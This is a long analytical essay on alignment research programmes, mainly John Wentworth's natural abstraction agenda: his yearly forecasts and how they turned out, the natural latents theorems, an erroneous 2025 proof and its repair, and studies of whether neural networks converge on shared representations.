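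Wentworth's optimism came mainly from other people's work. He wrote that by early 2022 he, Paul Christiano (the founder of ARC) and Scott Garrabrant had all arrived at roughly the same problem of how one mind's concepts correspond to another's. Interpretability researchers were approaching it experimentally. Wentworth guessed, with 40% confidence, that within one to two years the alignment field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks as its main work. Theorists would help by working out what kinds of mathematical structure to translate it into. Some of the evidence for this convergence was private. When a reader asked which of Garrabrant's work he meant, Wentworth replied that Garrabrant had not published much on the topic yet, and that he did not know what Garrabrant had been doing in recent months.

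He also changed his mind about the goal. He had assumed that an AI should learn human values in full, but now thought that an easier target, such as willingness to accept correction, might be enough for the first very capable systems. The choice depended on which targets an AI's own concepts could express. This didn't affect his daily work, because he expected every target to require a theory of abstraction.

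### 2023: a "grand theorem" and a "pragmascope"

*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) restates the reasoning from the beginning, with interpretability now at the centre. Under the plan, researchers would learn enough about abstraction to read an AI's concepts reliably, look among them for a good goal, and then edit the AI so that its planning aimed at that goal. Wentworth calls the last step "retargeting the search". He gives only about a 10% chance that an easier route would work, in which networks acquire human-like concepts on their own and rewarding good behaviour is then enough.

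Wentworth thought existing interpretability could not support this plan, because its researchers were guessing which units a network uses to represent things. For example, they might decide that each neuron stands for one concept, then find neurons that respond to several unrelated things. He concluded from such results that someone had picked the wrong units, although many people concluded that networks are inherently messy. He wanted a theory for deriving the right units from the network and its training environment.

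Two lines of research were to supply it. Wentworth's own would identify which structures in an environment are natural abstractions, and the other would identify which structures tend to form inside a trained system. He had once planned to do the second part himself through selection theorems, and he now thought that researchers in singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, were heading in the right direction with it. He hoped the two lines would together produce a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures inside a trained system come to match the natural abstractions around it.

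With such a theorem, researchers could probably build what Wentworth called a "pragmascope", which would serve much the same purpose as the thermometer of 2021. The user would train a network on some environment, find the internal structures that the theorem singles out, and translate them into a standard form that people can read. This would measure what counts as a thing in that environment. Wentworth called the theorem a medium-term goal and gave no date for it. In 2021 he had promised an algorithm within months, but by the end of 2023 he was hoping for a theorem needed to build such an instrument.

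The post also describes how he and his collaborator, David Lorell, checked the theory against examples. They imagined a rigid object in a computer simulation. One version stores the object as connected particles, and another as a grid of small cells that light up wherever the object is. In harder versions, the computer keeps replacing the particles or moving the cells. A good theory should imply that every version contains the same object. When an idea seemed workable, they programmed a small test in the Game of Life, a simple model of magnetism, or equations for chemicals that react as they spread. Programming took days, and they spent most of their time on discussion.

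Wentworth had run one such test some years before on *E. coli*, the bacterium from *The Plan*. Using equations that describe how the real organism steers towards food, he looked for a very simple model of the world inside it. This was a naive Bayes model, in which a single hidden cause accounts for everything that several observations have in common. The equations for matching the model to the bacterium were linear, so he could solve them, but the solutions were extremely unstable because his definition did not determine which match was correct. The test took little effort and was successful in that its failure pointed to what the theory was missing. He inferred that people rely on extra constraints when they see something as an agent, and that the obvious mathematical definitions omit them.

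### The image editor and fluid mechanics

In late 2023, Wentworth said he hoped products would provide more useful feedback than commentary on the technical work (*Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, Wentworth, Habryka and Lorell, 2023). The theory seemed ready for that test because a new version, based on natural latents, could handle approximation well, which earlier versions could not.

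A natural latent is a variable that an observer can work out from any of several parts of a system and that, once known, leaves the parts of the system independent of one another. For example, an observer can work out the temperature of a gas from any small region of it. Once the observer knows the temperature, one region gives almost no further information about a distant one.

Around the turn of the year, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor meant to let users change natural latents inside a standard image-generating network. Similar editors already existed, but the two hoped theirs would match human concepts better, so that a user could, for instance, move one person's head. They knew that even a correct theory usually needs many rounds of improvement before it works in practice. They tried to skip these rounds by choosing the easiest and crudest option at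 each step, and expected to learn something useful even if the editor failed.

The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from it, probably because every component was a shortcut. A bad result could have come from the theory or from any of the shortcuts, and nobody could tell which. At the end of 2024 Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake".

In a reply to a reader, Wentworth wrote that the 2022 experiment on a small digit network had worked about as well as the later one, but that he and Lorell had set a higher bar for the later one. In 2022 it was enough to move anything in the image in any natural way. So "quite well" in one yearly post and "not very well" in another describe about the same degree of success. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the posts to judge progress, because Wentworth grades each experiment against a standard that he sets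 himself and does not always state.

The same reader recalled the 2022 warning about theory running ahead of practice, and asked Wentworth whether the gap had proved harder to close than he expected. Wentworth said it had been about as hard as he expected. The reader worried that most of the difficulty would lie in getting any good results for deep learning, in which case further theorems about other systems would not be much progress. Wentworth worried instead that findings about today's networks would lose their relevance when the next kind arrived, and that only work supported by evidence from elsewhere would last. His worry is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test, since it gives him a reason to discount the systems on which other people could most easily try it.

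After working on the editor, Wentworth and Lorell returned to theory for some months and then spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. To simulate a fluid at several scales at once, engineers have to work out by hand which summaries of the small-scale motion matter at the larger scale. A theory of natural latents ought to make it possible to find those summaries automatically. Wentworth thought an ideal version of this method would make every existing fluid simulator obsolete. The project had produced nothing notable by the end of 2024. He was then working on another image-generating network, but the 2025 update reports no result from it.

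Wentworth's choice of images over text drew objections. Most interpretability research studies language models, which he thinks is a mistake. He wants to know how networks represent things like trees and dogs, and argues that pixels are much more directly connected to a physical dog than words are. Someone who finds a pattern linking "human" and "dog" in a language model still has to work out what it implies about humans and dogs. One commenter answered that the important questions at this stage are about how networks learn and organise themselves, and that the answers are probably much the same whatever the training data. Others pointed out that text is easier to study because it already comes in units close to human concepts. The dispute matters for the forecasts mainly because the AI systems people worry about are built on language models, so even a successful image editor would have left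 researchers with the task of extending the result to those models.

### 2024: odds "definitely below 50%"

Wentworth's update at the end of 2024 was his gloomiest. Much of his optimism had come from the hope that the whole field would soon find a paradigm and speed up, and he had "largely given up on that hope". He no longer gave a firm probability of a good outcome, but said it was "definitely below 50%". He and Lorell now assumed they would have to do more of the work themselves, with help from fewer people on narrower projects.

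Earlier that year, Wentworth and Lorell had estimated that they would need to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought this was possible because, by his estimate, working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. He called it "very plausible" if they could get regular feedback from experiments. The image editor was supposed to supply that feedback, but it had not.

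In 2022 Wentworth felt on pace or slightly ahead, but less than two years later he was short by a factor of three or four. The loss of the expected help accounts for some of this, though readers can't tell from the posts how much. He did at least lower his odds when a step they depended on had failed, as a forecaster should.

### Did the field turn to decoding networks?

The 40% guess from 2022 came due between December 2023 and December 2024. Interpretability research grew in that time. In its leading method, researchers looked for "sparse features", patterns inside a network of which only a few are active at once, and tried to say what each one stood for. This can fairly be described as decoding the internal language of neural networks.

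But Wentworth had predicted that it would become the main work of the whole field, with a matching body of theory, and it did not. Alignment researchers have also kept working on training methods, tests for dangerous behaviour and ways to monitor AI systems. Most interpretability researchers did not adopt his view of their subject. In 2024 Wentworth wrote that sparse features were probably far from a complete list of the patterns that matter, and that the lack of any theory of such patterns was a major obstacle. His loss of hope in a field-wide paradigm is also good evidence that none formed, since he had more reason than anyone to notice one.

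The group of theorists has remained small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates the equivalent of one to ten people working on the topic full time. They include Sam Eisenstat, whose theory of concepts, Condensation, is now the basis of a project at Resolution. A few theorists have therefore converged on related problems, as Wentworth said, but they are too few to make this a paradigm for the field.

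The guess was wrong, but it should not count heavily against him, because he had given it only a 40% chance of coming true. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. By this measure his error is 0.4² = 0.16, against 0.25 for someone who had said 50%. His greater error was to base so much of his optimism about the plan on a change in other people's research that he could not bring about.

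### 2025: one foothold, and a search for the next

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* Wentworth called natural latents "a major foothold" on natural abstraction, and wrote that one could reasonably call them the only rigorous one so far. He and Lorell had continued to publish on them, but were now working mainly on finding the next foothold. He described this search as wide open, and said they did not yet know what it would turn up.

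Wentworth could list what was missing. Natural latents help determine which information a high-level description should contain, but are much less help in deciding how to represent it. They may identify the variables in the laws that govern gases or electrical circuits, for example, but not the laws themselves. A fluid simulator of the kind he had tried to build in 2024 would need such laws. He and Lorell also did not know how to efficiently generate realistic small-scale detail from a high-level summary alone. They understood even less about how a network comes to represent the structure of its environment, which is the other half of the grand theorem.

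Robert Adragna, who studied the natural abstraction hypothesis during a fellowship with the research group Dovetail, adds a question to this list from outside the team. He asks which of the many natural latents in a set of data an AI would learn. Given a collection of dogs, "dog" is a natural latent because every dog carries the information that all of them share. But the members of any smaller group within the collection also share information, and ten dogs can form more than a thousand groups. A pragmascope that reported a latent for every group would be of little use, so the theory has to explain why a mind would learn "dog" in particular.

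In his 2021 plan, Wentworth expected to finish his work on abstraction and move on to other topics. He privately estimated that all the core concepts of agent foundations, starting with abstraction, would take about three years. By 2025 he was still working on abstraction and had largely left the later topics to others.

### The complaint about pace

A reader of the 2025 update wrote that Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress relative to how close he said he was, citing the estimate that a three- to fourfold gain in productivity would put the work basically on track. He thought this was because Wentworth was making the mistake that Francis Bacon had found in Aristotle's followers, who jumped from a few examples to the most general principles instead of working up to them in stages. In his view, natural latents grouped together very different things, such as a particular solid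 object and the general concept "tree". He suggested studying many particular words and concepts closely before trying to generalise.

Another commenter agreed, and argued that there may be no single theory to find. In this commenter's view, a powerful system of concepts probably depends on many separate ideas, as a strong economy does, and nobody looks for the formula for a strong economy. The commenter estimated that at least 10,000 people in history had added as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, and that most of the work remained. The first reader strongly disagreed with that figure and ranked Wentworth third among philosophers of alignment, but still thought the theory too simple and probably "basically useless". He also expected the plan to fail, because concepts such as love and humour may come naturally to human minds but not to an AI.

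Wentworth had given his best defence a year earlier, when he wrote that the results he and Lorell already had were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person, especially without a working source of experimental feedback. This may well be true, but he published no forecast in 2020 to compare them with. The defence also doesn't address his 2021 forecast, because he could have done better than he expected in 2020 and still fallen well short of what he forecast a year later.

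The critic admitted that he had not followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024, and his objection to generalising too early is a judgement about method that later results could overturn. But he was right about the pace of progress, and the evidence comes from Wentworth himself. After four years, the programme had one rigorous result to build on, no efficient algorithm for extracting abstractions and no application that met the researchers' own standard.

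Outsiders may not see all the progress. In January 2026 a former manager of MIRI's communications team began working full time with Wentworth on natural abstractions, and soon found that Wentworth had never properly written down or explained much of what he knew. One of the collaborator's tasks for the year was to write this up and post it. Having a second researcher may also make the work more productive, although the first months were mostly study. Wentworth had not published a 2026 update by early December, but it was not yet late, since he had posted the previous three between 29 and 31 December.

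The table lists his main forecasts. Where he gave only a duration, the due date is counted from December 2022 for the 40% guess and from December 2021 for the others.

| Forecast | First published | Date due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions, ready to demonstrate | December 2021 | First half of 2022 | Missed, and still missing at the end of 2025 |
| Engineers apply those algorithms to interpretability | December 2021 | After mid-2022 | Did not happen, for want of the algorithms |
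| A workable paradigm, for the field or at least for Wentworth | December 2021 | About December 2026 | Hope for the field largely gone by December 2024; next foothold still unknown in December 2025 |
| Better than even odds that the plan works in time | December 2021 | None | Unresolved; lowered to "definitely below 50%" in December 2024 |
| Core concepts of agent foundations in about three years | December 2022 (held privately from 2021) | About the end of 2024 | Missed; still incomplete at the end of 2025 |
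| Theory-practice gap crossed in about five more years | December 2022 (held privately from 2021) | About the end of 2029 | Open; no successful application by the end of 2025 |
| 40% chance that alignment research turns mainly to decoding networks | December 2022 | December 2023 to December 2024 | Did not happen, though interpretability grew |
| A "grand theorem" and a "pragmascope" | December 2023 | None ("medium term") | Neither achieved by the end of 2025 |
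| A simple product, if the work on an image-generating network succeeds | December 2023 | None | Condition not met; judged a major mistake |
| A further three- to fourfold gain in productivity, "very plausible" with experimental feedback | December 2024 | None | No such gain reported in December 2025 |

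## Natural abstractions: what has been proved and how well it holds up

Wentworth missed most of the dates he set himself, but his programme did produce theorems that others can check. Whether they support the natural abstraction hypothesis is harder to say, because the hypothesis combines several claims. According to *Natural Abstraction*, a forum page that quotes Wentworth's wording, it holds that in most systems the information that matters far away is much smaller than the system itself, that these small summaries are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use, and that many kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same ones.

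In March 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner published a long outside review, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, after checking with Wentworth that they had understood him. They distinguish two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The empirical claim is that many systems learn similar abstractions, and the mathematical claim is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant or conserved information.

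They argue for the empirical claim with the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, as would almost any other creature that had to predict the cat. It can ignore the position of each of the cat's hairs, because noise soon washes out their effects. But this doesn't guarantee that different minds will share concepts. One mind might track a gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only some weighted sum of the two. If every such mixture were equally natural, two minds could watch the same gear without sharing a single concept. The hypothesis therefore also requires the natural concepts to form a roughly discrete set.

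Much of interpretability depends on whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. If it is, what researchers learn from one network should help them understand the next. Otherwise, they may have to work out each network's concepts separately, and some of those concepts may have no human equivalent.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's first main result, the Telephone Theorem, is about how information is lost along a chain, as in the game where children whisper a message down a line. Let *X*₀, *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on be the states of a system at successive times, or in regions further and further away. Each state depends on earlier ones only through the state just before it, so information about *X*₀ can't increase along the chain. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and the loss at each step must shrink towards zero.

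The loss at a step measures how much an observer's beliefs about *X*₀ would differ between seeing *Xₙ* and seeing *Xₙ*₊₁. When the loss is zero, both states lead to the same beliefs. Those beliefs are then a conserved quantity, because the observer can compute them from either state and get the same result. So in the limit, only information about conserved quantities survives.

Suppose the message is a single bit, and each child passes it on wrongly 10% of the time. After twenty children, the final bit matches the original 50.6% of the time, hardly better than a guess. If every child copies the bit perfectly, it arrives intact no matter how long the line is. In the box of gas, an observer's knowledge of one molecule's velocity degrades like the badly copied bit, while the total energy is preserved like the perfectly copied one.

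The theorem is sound, and Chan wrote out a formal proof of it for the 2023 review. It concerns a limit, but it also implies that the losses along a finite chain can't add up to more than the information at the start. If *X*₁ carries 100 bits about *X*₀, at most ten later steps can each lose ten bits or more.

The result does not imply that the surviving information is small enough to serve as a concept. A library, for example, conserves billions of bits for centuries. Wentworth had written as if there would be few conserved quantities in practice. When Chan, Lang and Jenner objected, he agreed that he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim. He had relied on intuitions from physics, and now thought the assumption was arguably false in general.

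### Natural latents and translation

The Telephone Theorem leaves out the property on which natural latents build, that an observer can recover the information from any one part of the system. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that is not itself one of them, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observed parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

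- **Mediation**: *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ). The error is the number of bits that *X*₁ still reveals about *X*₂ to someone who knows Λ.
- **Redundancy**: each part alone determines Λ. The error is *H*(Λ | *X*₁) or *H*(Λ | *X*₂), the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who has seen only that part. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

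A latent that contains everything in *X*₁ satisfies mediation perfectly but usually fails redundancy, because all of *X*₁ can rarely be worked out from *X*₂, while an empty latent satisfies redundancy but usually fails mediation. A natural latent has to contain only what the two parts share, and often no such variable exists. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts and the parts are independent given that quantity.

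In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the bias has a mediation error of zero. Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, because the two medians are nearly always the same.

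A rough calculation confirms the figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so Carol is in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of 0.06, and her doubt is then about one bit. With batches of 500 flips the error would be about 0.08 bits, because it shrinks only with the square root of the batch size.

Carol's median is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than 1 bit of it. The bias, rounded to a sensible number of digits, comes much closer to being one. Finer rounding accounts for more of the shared information but makes the last digit harder to recover from a single batch.

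*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends splitting 1,000 rolls of a die into two or three large chunks before applying the mathematics, because a single roll gives little information about the die's bias and the error bounds grow with the number of parts.

The central theorem concerns any latent Λ that satisfies mediation and any latent Λ′ that satisfies redundancy over the same parts. It states that Λ determines Λ′, up to the errors:

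*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ *ε*(mediation) + 2*ε*(redundancy)

For Carol, this means that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

The proof is short. Suppose an observer knows Λ, so that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are now independent. If Λ′ could still take more than one value, *X*₁ would reveal which value it took, and this would be news about *X*₂, since *X*₂ determines Λ′ as well. Independent variables carry no news about each other, so Λ′ must have only one possible value. In the approximate version, the uncertainty about Λ′ can come only from information that the parts still share given Λ, or from a failure to read Λ′ off one of the parts, and these contributions add up to the bound. (Carol can read the median off the first batch without error, so for her the bound falls to 0.058 bits.)

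A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so every mediator determines it, and it determines every redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore contain the same information.

The result about translation concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but may explain them with different latents, each satisfying mediation. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, Bob's latent determines it, because every mediator determines a natural latent. Conversely, Bob is free to use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure only if hers is a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

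This completes the second step on the scale of delivery, and the theorem is more relevant to alignment than most results at that step. But it establishes only that Bob has the information, without showing how anyone would find or compute it. For example, the guarantee covers a Bob who has only memorised the pixels of one half of an image. If "dog" is a natural latent over the two halves, it is a function of those pixels, but this Bob has no concept of a dog that an interpretability researcher could locate. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents internally, since they are the smallest mediators. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs this claim, but they offer it as an intuition, without proof.

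The theorem also needs the assumption that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, as Wentworth and Lorell showed with a counterexample. In it, a channel takes in a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise, but each allows a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that the other is right. By the usual measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits. Yet Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's is empty, and both satisfy the conditions almost perfectly. A human and an AI will never make identical predictions about anything complicated, so applying the theorem to them requires a further assumption that excludes such cases.

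### The false proof of 2025 and its repair

Wentworth and Lorell used two definitions of a natural latent. The one above is "deterministic", because each part determines the latent. A "stochastic" natural latent satisfies a weaker form of redundancy, in which either part alone gives as much information about Λ as both parts together. Λ may then include noise that cannot be inferred from either part, such as the result of an unrelated coin toss.

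The comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* give the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether a person gets goosebumps. If both change at the same temperature, the exact temperature is a stochastic natural latent, since the mirror and the skin each indicate only which side of that threshold it is on. The deterministic latent is "warm" or "cold". Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists with errors not much larger. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof and worked on the problem themselves for most of four months.

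In 2025 they announced a proof in which the errors grew by a factor of about nine, and they expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. The proof depended on a result they had posted shortly before, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. There they replaced a latent with a fresh sample from its distribution given one of the parts. The new latent satisfies one redundancy condition perfectly, and they claimed it also satisfies the other nearly as well as the original did.

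That claim was false. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake about six weeks later, in October 2025, while working through the proof for a Dovetail project. Wentworth and Lorell had scaled all the errors down to be tiny, then used an approximation that treats the divergence between two distributions as a squared distance. The approximation only works when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one, and scaling doesn't change the ratio. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.0004 and 0.0001, which are much closer together, but the first is still four times the second.

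Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. Further work showed that the growth has no limit, so the theorem fails even with a larger constant. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical searches and attributed them to rounding errors. After checking, they were more than 80% sure that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

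They exaggerated the damage, at least to the 2025 paper. *Natural Latents* uses the deterministic definition throughout and its proofs never use resampling, so its theorems were unaffected. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* had already noted that assuming determinism from the start shortens the mathematics and gives better bounds, but gives up the resampling construction. Wentworth and Lorell did lose the assurance that the assumption excludes nothing important. This mattered for applications, because they considered stochastic latents easier to detect in data.

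The repair took until August 2026. Gillen soon reported that in every case he had searched, the best deterministic latent had at most twice the error of the best stochastic one, so he expected the conjecture to hold. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood described the pair's continuing attempts to prove it. On 31 October 2025 Lorell proved a version of the resampling result with a different error measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, though he was not sure this was the right measure. He then worked with language models for about a month and obtained a proof of the original conjecture, with the original measure, in the proof checker Lean. Someone who had formalised the conjecture independently confirmed that the proof settled that formalisation too.

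The theorem is now secure, but at first it only guaranteed that the errors of the deterministic latent add up to at most 1,771 times those of the stochastic one. If the stochastic latent's errors totalled 0.01 bits, the deterministic latent's could reach almost 18 bits, so that bound was too loose to be useful for most concepts. Other people, using their own AI models, reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, which would allow about one bit in the same example. Numerical tests suggest that the true value is near 2.

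Lorell declined to write the argument out in prose because it was too ugly, and said he wanted a simpler and more comprehensible proof. This is a real shortcoming for a programme that aims at understanding, since a proof that nobody can follow shows that the conjecture is true without explaining why. The episode is still good evidence of the programme's standards, because Wentworth and Lorell published their reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to find the mistake within weeks, and publicly admitted it as soon as they had checked it.

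### What the critics objected to

Chan, Lang and Jenner objected in 2023 that several of the programme's main claims lacked theoretical support, and that its results didn't show how a mind encodes an abstraction. They also doubted that the theory was a good way to find out whether different systems share abstractions. At that point, almost two years after Wentworth announced the project and more than three after he began the work, there had been no major empirical test.

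In the same year Soares published a harsher judgement. He had hoped for a theory of this kind and had questioned Wentworth about it at length, but he found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely. His main example was a theorem about redundant information that applies only to infinitely many variables. Wentworth had used windows as an illustration, saying that an observer could infer most properties of one window from others, and Soares objected that there are only finitely many windows. He didn't doubt that the theorem was true, but he could find no version that worked in finite cases.

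He also examined a theorem about summaries. Very roughly, if a small summary of some data keeps all the information the data contain about a hidden cause, then the probabilities have a particular convenient form. Soares replied that this assumes the conclusion. He wanted to know why small summaries are so often possible, and when. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and thanked him for pointing it out.

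The later work answers the objection about infinity, because the 2025 theorem needs only two variables and its errors are finite and can be calculated. The theorem does much less to close the gap. Wentworth and Lorell state the conditions two parts of the world must meet for a natural latent to exist, but they don't explain why so much of the world should meet them. For that they rely on examples, such as gases, dice, and systems in which some features change slowly while everything else changes fast.

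Soares guessed that if the definition became loose enough to include windows, there would be a great many natural abstractions, and which ones a mind noticed would depend on its architecture, training and goals. Adragna's later questions about groups of dogs suggest the same thing, and the theorems don't rule it out.

In the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the critic who found the theory too simple also doubted that love and humour would be natural concepts for an AI, because they depend on the architecture of the human mind. An AI that predicts people well will probably have to model these concepts, since people talk about them and act on them constantly. But the critic pointed out that people extend and revise their values as they reflect on them, in ways that depend on how human minds work. An AI might accurately predict what people call kind today without having any variable for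 what they would endorse after long reflection. The theorem on translation doesn't rule this out, because it covers only variables that mediate between things both parties already predict in the same way.

### Do different networks learn the same representations?

The empirical claim has been tested much more than the mathematics, mostly by people outside the programme. Older evidence was mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite image networks that develop similar circuits and classify examples in a similar order. But they also cite a 2023 experiment in which networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a mathematical task.

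The recent debate began in 2024, when Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that networks with different training goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence of convergence. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures and found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image network's representations, and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model's. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. A score of 1 means that the lists are always identical, and chance gives about 0.01. Better language models had higher scores.

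In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making a network deeper or wider can in itself raise these similarity scores. To correct for this, they randomly re-paired the inputs, recalculated the scores, and counted only the similarity above that baseline. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

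*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports the same neighbour test on up to a million pictures, and in one case 15 million. The link between a language model's quality and its score weakens as the collection grows. With 15 million items, the overlap was about 800 times that expected by chance, but if each list has ten neighbours, only about one neighbour in 1,900 was shared. A plausible explanation is that in a small collection the nearest neighbour of a dog is any other dog, so two networks need only agree on broad categories. In a large collection, they would have to agree on which of many thousands of dogs is most similar.

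*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Agreement about the relations between items persisted after the scores were corrected, and it generally increased with a model's capacity, both locally and across the whole collection. Part of this result depends on the spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins all the items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), published a month later, cautions that agreement between two trees is mostly the familiar agreement about neighbours, because a spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. The trees share more of their other links than chance would produce, but larger models have no established tendency to share more.

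These tests support a modest version of convergence. Image and language models overlap in which things they represent as similar far more than chance would predict, and within small collections the overlap is greater for better models. The evidence that they share a detailed model of the world is much weaker.

Even strong convergence could have causes other than the structure of the world. In *An Ontology of Representations*, posted in February 2026, Margot Stakenborg argues on philosophical rather than experimental grounds that networks converge because they learn from the same source. People chose what to photograph, how to frame it and how to describe it, so image and language models both learn a human view of things at a human scale. Combining more datasets would not remove this influence, because people and their instruments produced all of them. She expects that a network trained only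 on quantum simulations, or on the large-scale structure of the universe, might learn quite different concepts.

One reader replied with their own experimental results. A network that had learned which things occur close together in time lost 95% of its signal when the reader shuffled the order of events, and the same method worked on both text and gene data. The reader concluded that the structure of the world constrains what networks learn more than Stakenborg allows. But identical networks in these experiments also learned very different things, depending on whether the dataset was small enough to memorise. A network that reached 97% accuracy in training had memorised its data, and nothing it learned transferred to new material. Another reached only 43% on a larger dataset but had learned concepts that did transfer.

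The training method is another possible cause. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof about simplified networks whose layers perform only linear operations. Two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches), end up with the same representation except for a rotation. Most of the solutions that fit the data equally well don't match in this way, so the agreement comes from how the networks learn. The proof also suggests at least six ways the agreement could fail. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) dispute a similar inference in neuroscience, that because artificial networks resemble brains, there are representations every capable system would share.

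Stakenborg accepts the theorems about natural latents but objects to how they are applied to the real world. She argues that even the macroscopic description of a gas depends on how an observer groups the microscopic states. This weakens the gas example less than she thinks, because energy remains a good summary under almost any sensible way of dividing up the box. The objection is more serious for ordinary concepts, because the theorem on translation assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they observe into *X*₁ and *X*₂, and minds with very different senses might not.

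The convergence studies are therefore weak evidence for or against the theorems. They measure which items a network places close together, not whether one of its variables satisfies mediation and redundancy. Even perfect convergence would not show that the shared concepts are natural latents, and since the theorems apply only to latents that meet their conditions, a complete lack of convergence would not contradict them. A direct test would measure the mediation and redundancy errors, in bits, for a concept such as "tree" in real data, then check whether the concepts with small errors are the ones that different networks share. Wentworth and Lorell have described part of such a test, a search of a dataset for three variables that each mediate between the other two.

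### What the theory still lacks

Wentworth has made some progress on representation, one of the gaps listed in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. Chan, Lang and Jenner had already found it missing in 2023. He looks for parts of a summary that are themselves natural over different regions, and can sometimes recover a sensible breakdown this way, such as dividing an electronic circuit into separate wires and transistors.

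He would like to explain why engineers and scientists draw almost everything, from circuits to chains of dependency, as boxes joined by lines. One commenter suggests that the reason lies in people rather than in the world. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because it would need so many arrows that no one could follow it. If the commenter is right, the format is natural only for minds that can keep track of few things at once. Another commenter thought rules of thumb might at least explain why methanol doesn't freeze at −108°C.

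The programme also still lacks high-level laws and an efficient way to derive them from small-scale behaviour. Sampling, which means filling in small-scale detail from a summary, is difficult because neighbouring regions interact at their boundaries. The temperature of a gas captures all the information that distant regions carry about a small patch, but molecules just outside the patch still affect those just inside it. Generating the patch would first require generating a realistic boundary, and Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to do that either.

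## The learning-theoretic agenda: its problems, its people and what Kosoy says about time

Vanessa Kosoy describes her plan as a list of problems and a sequence of stages, whereas Wentworth attached dates and odds to his. She worked in the software industry, mainly on computer vision, and began researching alignment in her free time. Grants from MIRI and later the Long-Term Future Fund let her do it full time. She first set out the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and updated it in April 2023 in a long article, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023).

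### What a proof of alignment would be worth

The agenda's goal is a general theory of agents with which someone could prove, under stated assumptions, that a particular AI design is aligned. Kosoy's model is cryptography, where engineers can see from a security proof which assumptions they have to check, although the proof doesn't help a user whose password is a birthday. Without a proof, the case for a design is a series of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or rest on an assumption that nobody has noticed.

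Kosoy thinks the theory must cover every basic feature of intelligent agency. If people don't understand one of these features, an AI built without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, dangerous AIs, which is the job she has in mind. If the AI does have the feature, nobody can explain how it works, and it is probably misaligned because very few possible goals are good for people. The argument is weaker if aligned AI doesn't have to do that job alone, because a limited system that people understand might then be enough. But if Kosoy is right, solving four of her five problems may provide far less than four fifths of the value of solving them all.

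In a review of the 2023 article, Kosoy's spouse, Marcus Ogren, suggests that parts of the theory could warn other researchers of unknown pitfalls or give them tools to use piecemeal. He considers this outcome much worse than a provably aligned AI but far more likely.

### AIXI and its five gaps

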